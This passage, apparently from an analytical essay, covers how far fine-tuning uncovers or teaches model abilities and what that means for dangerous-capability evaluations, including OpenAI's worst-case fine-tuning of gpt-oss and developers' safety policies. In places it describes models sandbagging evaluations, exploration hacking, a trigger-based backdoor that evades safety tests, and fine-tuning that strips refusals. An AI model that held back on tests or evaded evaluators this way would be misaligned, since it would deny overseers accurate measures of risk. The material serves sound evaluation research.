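They also give an exact definition of removal. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights before unlearning and *U*(θ) its weights afterwards. Unlearning has removed the information about the answer if and only if

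> *I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. This can be put as a counterfactual. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but if it had been founded in 1949, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using 628 questions for training and 157 for testing in each run. On facts learned in pretraining, models retrained after unlearning reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. This was true of all three unlearning methods, at settings that did little harm to the model's other knowledge.

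Most of the knowledge was evidently still there, although the figure slightly overstates the recovery, because a model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70 per cent, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 36 per cent. A recovery rate of 88 per cent would then mean a score of about 62 per cent, which is 81 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score.

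To check that the training wasn't teaching the answers, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. They took a model that had never learned these birth years, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It scored at most 31.2 per cent, a little above guessing. That was the best result from several settings on a fairly small test, so much of the difference is probably luck.

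They then fine-tuned a model on the invented birth years and tested three unlearning methods on it. Retraining brought back most of the accuracy after one method, but the recovery rate was below 35 per cent after the other two, so in those cases the retrained model did hardly better than one that had never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they cite Jain and colleagues' wrapper findings. They therefore warn that researchers who test unlearning on facts taught by fine-tuning may overestimate how well it works on knowledge from pretraining.

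A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts are gone. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some of them might not uncover the others. To test their retraining method on a difficult case, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers. They then trained only the second half to conceal some people's birth years and still give other people's. Accuracy on the concealed facts fell to 35 per cent, and retraining raised it to 83 per cent. This is encouraging evidence that the method can recover hidden facts, though these facts were hidden in an artificial way.

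Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the design doesn't suit skills, because an ability such as programming is hard to divide into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. An evaluator could use it for Finnish vocabulary, since knowing the Finnish for "dog" gives no clue to the Finnish for "rain". But practice with one letter helps with the next, so an improvement on new letters could come from either recovery or teaching.

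### Topics a model has never read about

Training on unrelated data leaves even less doubt about where a model's answers came from. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) report that such training could almost completely restore a model's performance after unlearning. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, or rephrasing the questions in simple ways, could also increase accuracy more than tenfold. None of these methods could have taught the model the facts it was supposed to have forgotten.

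In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave unrelated training to models that had missed a topic in pretraining. They pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first removed about 8 per cent of the documents to exclude biology that might be relevant to biological weapons. They tested the models on fairly harmless questions as a proxy for the dangerous knowledge. On questions without answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge was about as good as that of the unfiltered models.

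For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues took models pretrained on the full data and suppressed the same knowledge afterwards. These models and the filtered ones appeared to lack the knowledge to a similar degree. The researchers then trained both kinds on encyclopedia articles. The suppression quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology questions stayed the same. This fits the wrapper findings, in models about 75 times as large as the largest that Jain and colleagues used.

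O'Brien and colleagues also trained the filtered models directly on text about the missing topics. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards added after pretraining. Other researchers had consistently undone such safeguards within several hundred steps. If that much relevant text has little effect on a model that lacks the knowledge, a suppressed model that recovers the knowledge within a few hundred steps almost certainly still had it.

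The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 per cent of the pretraining data, and O'Brien and colleagues say this isn't a very large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms. They add that other kinds of training might work better. Their result shows that the gap remained after this much of one kind of training, but someone with a larger budget might still close it.

A filtered model's score can also rise without the model learning the missing facts. On the original version of the biology test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so O'Brien and colleagues used versions that make such tricks harder. When they trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, the scores still often rose. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. An evaluator who saw only the higher scores might have thought the training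 had uncovered or taught knowledge, when it had probably done neither.

Like the unfiltered models, the filtered models did well on questions about the missing topics when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They lacked particular facts but had kept the general ability to understand a biology text and answer questions about it.

Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies such as writing insults. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that precise facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic. If that is right, filtering can't produce a control model that never learned certain abilities, because a model can piece them together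 from ordinary text. For example, it would be much harder to filter out everything that teaches a model to be polite than to filter out Finnish.

### Small models as a guide to larger ones

On some tests, models do no better than guessing until they reach a certain size or amount of pretraining, and then their scores start to climb. Researchers call this emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on the task makes scores start to climb in weaker models. They used this to predict when larger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

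They measure a model's progress by its pretraining loss *L*, which is lower the better the model predicts text. They describe its score on a task as

> score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

where *B* is roughly the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which scores begin to climb, and *A* is how steeply they climb. Fine-tuning on *D* examples raises *E*, and more examples raise it further:

> *E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

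Snell and colleagues estimate *k*, α and *C* by fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data. They then reduce *D* to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to find the loss at which a model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

In an invented example, guessing scores 25, *A* is 100, and *E* is 1.9 with a prompt and 2.2 after fine-tuning. A model with a loss of 2.1 scores 25 with a prompt and 35 after fine-tuning. A model with a loss of 2.3 scores 25 either way.

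Snell and colleagues used only models with 3 billion weights to predict the loss at which scores would start to climb in models with 7 and 13 billion. Their predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests. They could predict success in models trained with up to 4.3 times as much computing power as the ones they used on a test of general knowledge and 3.9 times as much on school mathematics, but only 1.9 times on common sense and 2.3 times on grammar. They also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to succeed on a difficult programming test at around 325 billion weights, but they couldn't check this because the largest available version had 70 billion.

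Snell and colleagues leave open whether the small models had the ability all along and fine-tuning uncovered it, and say that fine-tuning might instead speed up an underlying change in the model. Their results do show that the starting weights matter, because models with too high a loss got the same examples and still performed close to chance. But this only shows that the other models were a better starting point, not that they already had the ability, since a model with more of the skill's ingredients would also need fewer examples.

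The gradual shift in *E* also counts against the idea that fine-tuning only uncovers an ability. Each increase in the data lets slightly weaker models succeed, and the curve doesn't show where fine-tuning stops uncovering an ability and starts teaching it. More fine-tuning seems to compensate for less pretraining, up to a point. Measuring excess description length for models on either side of the threshold might show whether the weaker ones need to learn much more information.

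The prediction is also about a different model. If a small model can learn a task from a few hundred examples, that may be a good sign that a larger one will do the task without them, but it doesn't show that the small model can already do the task well.

The table compares the cases that involved training:

| Prior ability | Training given | Recovery or gain | Inference allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
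| Counted a's until fine-tuning changed its answers | Counting a's | Perfect after 100 to 3,000 steps | The old ability largely survived, most clearly when recovery took under 1,000 steps |
| Had only counted b's | Counting a's | Perfect after 4,500 steps, at the higher learning rate only | Training taught the network to count a's, building on related skills |
| Knew facts from pretraining before unlearning | Other unlearned facts | At least 88 per cent of the original model's accuracy | Most of the facts were still in the weights |
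| Never learned the invented birth years | Other invented birth years | At most 31.2 per cent correct | Learning some of these facts doesn't teach the others |
| Knew the biology before suppression | Unrelated text | Rapid | The suppression had hidden the knowledge |
| Never read about the biology | Unrelated text | None | There was no knowledge to uncover |
| Never read about the biology | About 300 million tokens on the topic | The gap persisted | Teaching the knowledge takes far more than uncovering it |
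| Guessed at the task, but had a fairly low pretraining loss | Examples of the task | Better than guessing | The model was a better starting point than weaker ones, but may not have had the ability |

The evaluators with the Finnish letters can't easily build the best of these controls, because removing Finnish from the pretraining data would mean pretraining the model again. But if the developer saved earlier versions of the model, the evaluators could take one from halfway through pretraining and fine-tune it on the same 400 letters. If it still writes almost no good replies, the letters aren't enough by themselves, and the second half of pretraining must have contributed something important. If it also writes 170 good replies, either it already knew enough Finnish or the letters taught it, and the evaluators need to try an even earlier version.

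## How evaluations of dangerous capability depend on these claims

The evaluators with the Finnish letters wanted to know what the base model knew before they trained it. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights may not need to know this. If 400 examples make a model useful for building a weapon, the harm to victims is much the same whether the examples taught the model something new or drew out what it already knew. The difference matters a great deal for other decisions.

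### What people could do with a model, and what it might do in use

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), the Redwood Research essay on fine-tuning mentioned earlier, Clymer says a capability evaluation sets an upper limit on how a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. An example is the number of backdoors (hidden ways into a program) the model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator builds a test task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it, gets the best performance she can from the model, and extrapolates to the real task.

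An evaluator may be trying to estimate either of two upper limits. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of the model by prompting it, building software around it or training it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the worst that the model might do if something it meets in use triggers behaviour that ordinary tests didn't reveal. In both cases the evaluator uses a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the threat she is worried about. For example, a red team (a group of people playing the attackers) can stand in for terrorists, and a copy of the model trained to do its worst can stand in for the model as it might behave after deployment.

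Setting an upper limit on what people could do with a model requires a different counterfactual from setting one on what the model might do in use. For the first, the evaluator asks whether any training run within people's budget would produce a model that does the task. It doesn't matter whether the training teaches the model the task or elicits an ability it already had, because an attacker ends up with the same model either way. For the second, she asks how the model would behave with its present weights in situations it hasn't met yet. Nobody trains the model further in those situations. She trains it only to measure what it can already do, so if her training teaches it something, her measurement is too high.

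Suppose a model plants a backdoor that reviewers miss in 5 per cent of trials. After evaluators train a copy on 500 examples of well-hidden backdoors, it succeeds in 60 per cent. If the developer is about to publish the weights, the relevant figure is 60 per cent. If the developer will keep the weights and worries only that the model might plant backdoors unasked, the relevant figure could be anything from 5 to 60 per cent, depending on how much of the ability the model learned from the examples. To estimate that, the developer needs the measures and controls from earlier sections, such as excess description length and models known to lack the ability.

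When nobody outside the company can train a model, only its existing abilities matter. Few models fit that description perfectly. Users may be able to teach a model something by putting hundreds of worked examples in a prompt. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, and thieves may steal the weights. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company has since replaced, included some margin for both fine-tuning by customers and theft in the months after a test.

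### The argument from a failed attempt

A developer who thinks that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous can argue as follows:

1. Evaluators trained the model for the dangerous task, and its best score was below the threshold.
2. Their effort was at least equal to that of anyone who will have the model, for as long as it matters.
3. A model that scores below the threshold on the test can't do the real task.
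4. Nothing kept the model from showing an ability in the test that it would show elsewhere.

Therefore nobody will get the model to do the dangerous task, and it won't do it unaided.

The claim about equal effort is easiest to defend when the evaluators have clearly better people and equipment. Clymer imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for. But equal effort doesn't guarantee an equal result, because evaluators with a larger budget may still miss a training run that they could have found and that an attacker does find.

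The number of attackers also matters. Suppose any one competent team has a 1 per cent chance of finding a training recipe that works. The evaluators will almost certainly fail, and they may truthfully report that they tried as hard as any attacker would. But if 100 teams try independently, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. That team can publish its trained weights, so nobody else needs to train anything. The evaluators should therefore compare themselves with the luckiest attacker rather than the typical one.

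Clymer treats elicitation as a way to find an upper limit on a model's performance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". These positions are compatible. The evaluators' best score shows that someone can get at least that level of performance from the model. It is an upper limit on what particular people will get only if the evaluators have a reason to think those people won't do better.

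Extrapolating from a test to a real task is most reliable when the test is an easier part of that task. A model that can't break into a small simulated network is unlikely to break into a company's well-defended one. Extrapolation is less reliable when the real task can be done without the ability the test measures. For example, a model may fail questions about laboratory methods that a user could look up in a book, but still give that user excellent advice when an experiment goes wrong.

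That leaves the possibility that something blocked the ability. Clymer distinguishes obstacles that affect many tasks from those that affect only a few. Training a model to help with every request will probably remove a general reluctance to cause harm, as long as the training includes some harmful requests. This training is less likely to remove an obstacle that appears only on the few tasks where failure would be strategically useful to the model.

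To remove such an obstacle, the evaluator would want to train the model on those tasks, but that may teach the model to do them. Clymer's example is a model that might evade safety testing by waiting to misbehave until it sees the year 2024 in a prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this trick from direct training, so success would be almost no evidence of what the model could do before. If the evaluator trains the model on different tasks to avoid teaching it the trick, the obstacle may remain.

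Splitting a small set of tasks at random doesn't solve the problem. In another of Clymer's examples, a developer splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on the task of colluding with other models, that task has an even chance of ending up in the test half. If it does, training never penalises the model for holding back, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model can't collude.

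An evaluator who wants to limit what attackers could do can avoid this dilemma by training the model on the dangerous task itself. Attackers would do the same, so it doesn't matter if her training teaches the model something new. An obstacle she can't remove doesn't matter either if attackers can't remove it, unless the model holds back only when it is being tested. An evaluator who wants to know what the model might do unaided can't avoid the dilemma this way. She can accept the higher score after training as a cautious estimate, or try to work out how much of it comes from what she taught the model.

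Elicitation can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Human demonstrations may teach a model to work like a human when it would do better working another way. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model trained to imitate the humans might well have done worse. Clymer also points out that a future model might learn over weeks of use, and that developers may have no practical way to train it to show what it can learn in that time.

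During reinforcement learning, a model could avoid the strategies that would earn a reward, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Clymer thinks the crudest cases are easy to handle, because a supervisor can tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does. This works only if the supervisor can think of the strategy.

### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

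OpenAI applied this kind of argument before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download and train. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and computer security.

OpenAI's researchers specified a training budget more fully than most people who make claims about further training. Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, good facilities for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data on harmful subjects, and a seven-figure budget in US dollars for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the researchers used the training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

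The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to browse the web while reasoning. The training data included public question sets, material made with biosecurity specialists, and laboratory protocols into which o3, another OpenAI model, had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find.

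For computer security, the researchers used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a terminal and a web browser, but they blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The table compares the trained model with o3 and other open-weight models. The version of o3 in the biology comparison had no tendency to refuse. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks.

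| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit biological knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting real laboratory work | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four SecureBio tests | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |
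| Professional security challenges | Worse | Not compared |

Some of the rise in the biology scores clearly did not come from new knowledge. The released model scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused all of them. After training, it scored higher than the human experts, who got roughly 20 per cent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and to the browsing tool. The model was weakest at finding errors in protocols, so they made training data specifically for that task, but it still fell short of the experts.

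Training improved performance very little in computer security. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five more realistic exercises that required a series of steps in a simulated network, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful solutions didn't help, and no other method they tried added more than four percentage points.

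Repeated attempts would help a patient attacker. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional set at least once. Someone searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

OpenAI's conclusion depends on a comparison with o3, not on a test score with a known connection to real danger. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. OpenAI reasons that gpt-oss, even after this training, is no more capable than a model that wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. This is sensible if the tests put models in roughly the right order of danger, but if OpenAI misjudged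 o3, its conclusion about gpt-oss could be wrong too. The results in biology are also closer than "below o3" suggests, since SecureBio's tests found the two models about equal.

The tests can't detect small differences. One of the biology tests has only 52 questions, so if a model gets half of them right, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 14 percentage points in each direction.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data were fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have got better results from systems in which one agent tracks the work and delegates parts of it to others. Restoring the biology documents that OpenAI filtered out of pretraining might also help.

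The researchers did look for signs that pretraining data were holding gpt-oss back. OpenAI had roughly halved several of its biology-related datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut this way. The researchers suggest that attackers may gain little from a quick round of extra biology training. This is weak evidence about the most dangerous material, which OpenAI had tried to remove altogether, because a model may learn nearly as much from half of a large collection of ordinary biology texts as from all of it.

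The computer-security result seems the least likely to last. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools, ignored hints and abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than for reasons specific to security. Wallace and colleagues reasonably infer that more security training wouldn't have fixed this. But developers are trying to remove these weaknesses, and someone who later finds an inexpensive way to make an existing model more persistent could improve its hacking without any new data about hacking.

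### From a high score to a dangerous model

Even if training had raised gpt-oss well above the threshold, that alone would not have shown that the model was dangerous. Attackers would also have to be able to carry out the training, success on the test would have to lead to success in reality, and the trained model would have to give attackers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

Evaluators may have skills that attackers lack, which can undermine the claim about attackers. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably takes more expertise than a novice has. A model that could help a novice may therefore exist only if an expert trains it. This gives some protection against a novice working alone, but much less against one who downloads a version that an expert has published. People have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight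 models.

Testing a model on an easy part of a task is often better for ruling danger out than for establishing it, because failing is strong evidence that the model can't do the whole task, while passing is only weak evidence that it can. Wallace and colleagues make this point about their security exercises. Showing that a model is dangerous requires a harder and more realistic test, such as watching novices try to carry out harmless laboratory work with the model's help.

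Whether the training taught the ability matters even for an open-weight model. If the same data would make any comparable model dangerous, withholding this one achieves little, and guarding the data makes more sense. Evaluators can check this by giving the same training to a model that is already available. If both models then score 70 per cent, releasing the new one adds little risk, even if the older one scored only 50 per cent before the training.

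OpenAI gave gpt-oss extra training but compared it with open-weight models as their developers had released them, apart from one commercial product that was probably a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what those models could do in the worst case. The study therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had, which makes its reassuring conclusion about added risk more credible.

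Comparisons with existing models are known to miss capability gains that build up over many releases. If each new release scores only three points above the last, every developer can truthfully say that its model adds very little, but after ten releases the best available model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk.

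Success after training is even weaker evidence of danger when a model stays on a company's servers, because the trained copy may be dangerous when the original isn't, and only the original will be in use. But if the company can't tell how much of the ability came from the training, it may reasonably act on the trained copy's higher score, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one.

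### What developers undertake to do

Under OpenAI's framework, the amount of elicitation depends on who will have access to the model. Evaluations should approximate everything the relevant attacker could extract from it, so OpenAI commits to using the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. OpenAI gives fine-tuning as an example of what evaluators should do if it plans to release the weights. Releasing weights or offering fine-tuning can also trigger a new assessment of a model OpenAI has already assessed.

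This closely follows the logic of human-bounding elicitation. For models that deliberately underperform, the framework separately proposes either a method that overcomes the underperformance or a cautious upper estimate of the true score. It also assumes that a fine-tuned version of a model below the High threshold will normally be below it too, unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This assumption concerns OpenAI's own further training, and how safe it is depends on how much training the company does and how close the original model was to the threshold.

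Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for spending 1 per cent of computing power on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer below the thresholds. In 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of attackers, because specific methods can become outdated.

The 2025 version still described the work in some detail. Anthropic had to show that researchers with the resources of realistic attackers couldn't get sufficiently useful results from the model. It had to test the model without the safety training that might hide an ability, and consider what an attacker could gain from fine-tuning, supporting software and expert prompting. At a minimum, it would fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less. If Anthropic couldn't show that the model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed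 it.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 doesn't specifically require fine-tuning or other elicitation. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, including evidence about their capabilities, and to put significant effort into investigating the case that they are dangerous. It also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their models won't enable catastrophes. For the more serious thresholds, that argument should cover attackers who steal a model's weights and modify them. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

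This change has some merit, because a rule that fixes the elicitation method may force evaluators to keep using a poor one, and a company can satisfy it without learning much. But outsiders could hold Anthropic to the old minimum of basic fine-tuning. Under the new policy, they have to read each report to find out what the evaluators did and judge whether it was enough.

Anthropic's own record shows why someone might want to check how well a model's capabilities were elicited. According to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged in 2024 that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. But a member of its Alignment Stress-Testing team, commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its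 RSP*, wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, though the models were so far below the thresholds that they were unlikely to cross them even with better elicitation.

The evaluators' effort had therefore fallen short of what an attacker might manage, but their conclusion still held because the model was well below the threshold. Anthropic now has a smaller margin. When it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model hadn't reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

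Legal requirements are also becoming relevant. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models calls for them to maintain a safety framework. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a framework document with passages keyed to the code. The document includes state-of-the-art elicitation to avoid underestimating a model, appropriate safety margins, and new tests at set points during development and deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the code and also covers a Californian law on frontier AI. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

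For the most capable models, developers have partly stopped relying on the argument from failure. OpenAI treats all three models in the GPT-5.6 family as High in both biology and computer security in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It no longer has to argue that nobody could train them up to that level, and it bases its case for releasing them on safeguards. It still needs evidence about capability for thresholds it believes the models haven't reached, such as the one for AI self-improvement.

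A month later, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the higher "Critical" threshold in computer security. This is a weaker claim than saying Astra had reached it, but it makes sense to act on it, because evaluators may never be able to rule out every training run, prompt and tool that could push a model past a threshold it is already close to.

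### Released weights and later methods

OpenAI tested gpt-oss using the training methods of 2025, but people can keep the weights indefinitely. An argument that covers "anyone who will have the model" therefore has to cover people using methods that nobody has invented yet. Clymer doubts that a developer could ever find a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community.

Later methods let a given budget achieve more and let more people afford a given result. If the cost of reaching a certain level of performance halved every year, performance that takes a $1 million training run today would cost about $31,000 in five years. A developer who had tested only what rich attackers could do would then have to consider almost anyone as a possible attacker.

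Davidson, Denain and colleagues made an early estimate of such gains in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). They reviewed methods for improving a finished model, such as training it to use tools, prompting it better, or having it choose among several answers. They measured each improvement by how much more computing power the original training would have needed to match it. Most methods were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

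A safety margin is meant to absorb gains from new methods. Suppose the danger threshold on a test is 60 points, the best score evaluators get from the model is 45, and each doubling of training computing power adds 5 points. A new method that helps as much as a fivefold increase in computing power (2.3 doublings) would raise the score to about 57, still below the threshold. One that helps as much as a twentyfold increase (4.3 doublings) would raise it to about 67. Two fivefold methods would also raise the score above 60 if their effects multiplied, though they may overlap.

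By the same arithmetic, a sixfold buffer like the one in Anthropic's first policy would cover a fivefold gain but not a twentyfold one. The example also assumes that scores rise smoothly with computing power. If an ability emerges abruptly, a margin that looks comfortable can disappear quickly. Anthropic abandoned the fixed buffer partly because evaluators couldn't confidently say how large it should be, and it conceded in its 2025 policy that the effects of later modifications were very difficult to estimate.

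Evaluators can also express the margin as an amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 300 million tokens of training on the biology that had been filtered out. Along with the highest score, a developer could report how much data and computing power it took to reach the threshold, or how much was used without reaching it. This would show more directly what an attacker has to supply, although better methods would shrink this margin too.

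The other reply is to test repeatedly. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts both computation and better algorithms. Between assessments, the company would informally forecast how far scores might rise with further training and elicitation. Clymer recommends a similar combination of forecasting and monitoring. This approach replaces a question about all future methods with a series of questions about the next few months, which evaluators may be able to answer.

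Testing a model periodically works if the developer can respond to a bad result. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it, provided that nobody has stolen the weights. A company that has published the weights can still repeat its tests and warn people about what it finds, but it can't get the weights back. Its safety margin therefore has to last as long as the model remains useful to an attacker, rather than just until the next assessment.

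Any danger added by releasing gpt-oss may not last forever. Later methods can make an old model better, but they usually help newer models too, and an attacker who can download a stronger model has little reason to keep working on gpt-oss. The old release then adds almost nothing to the danger, but only because someone has released a stronger model, whose developer had to make the same safety argument with less room for error.
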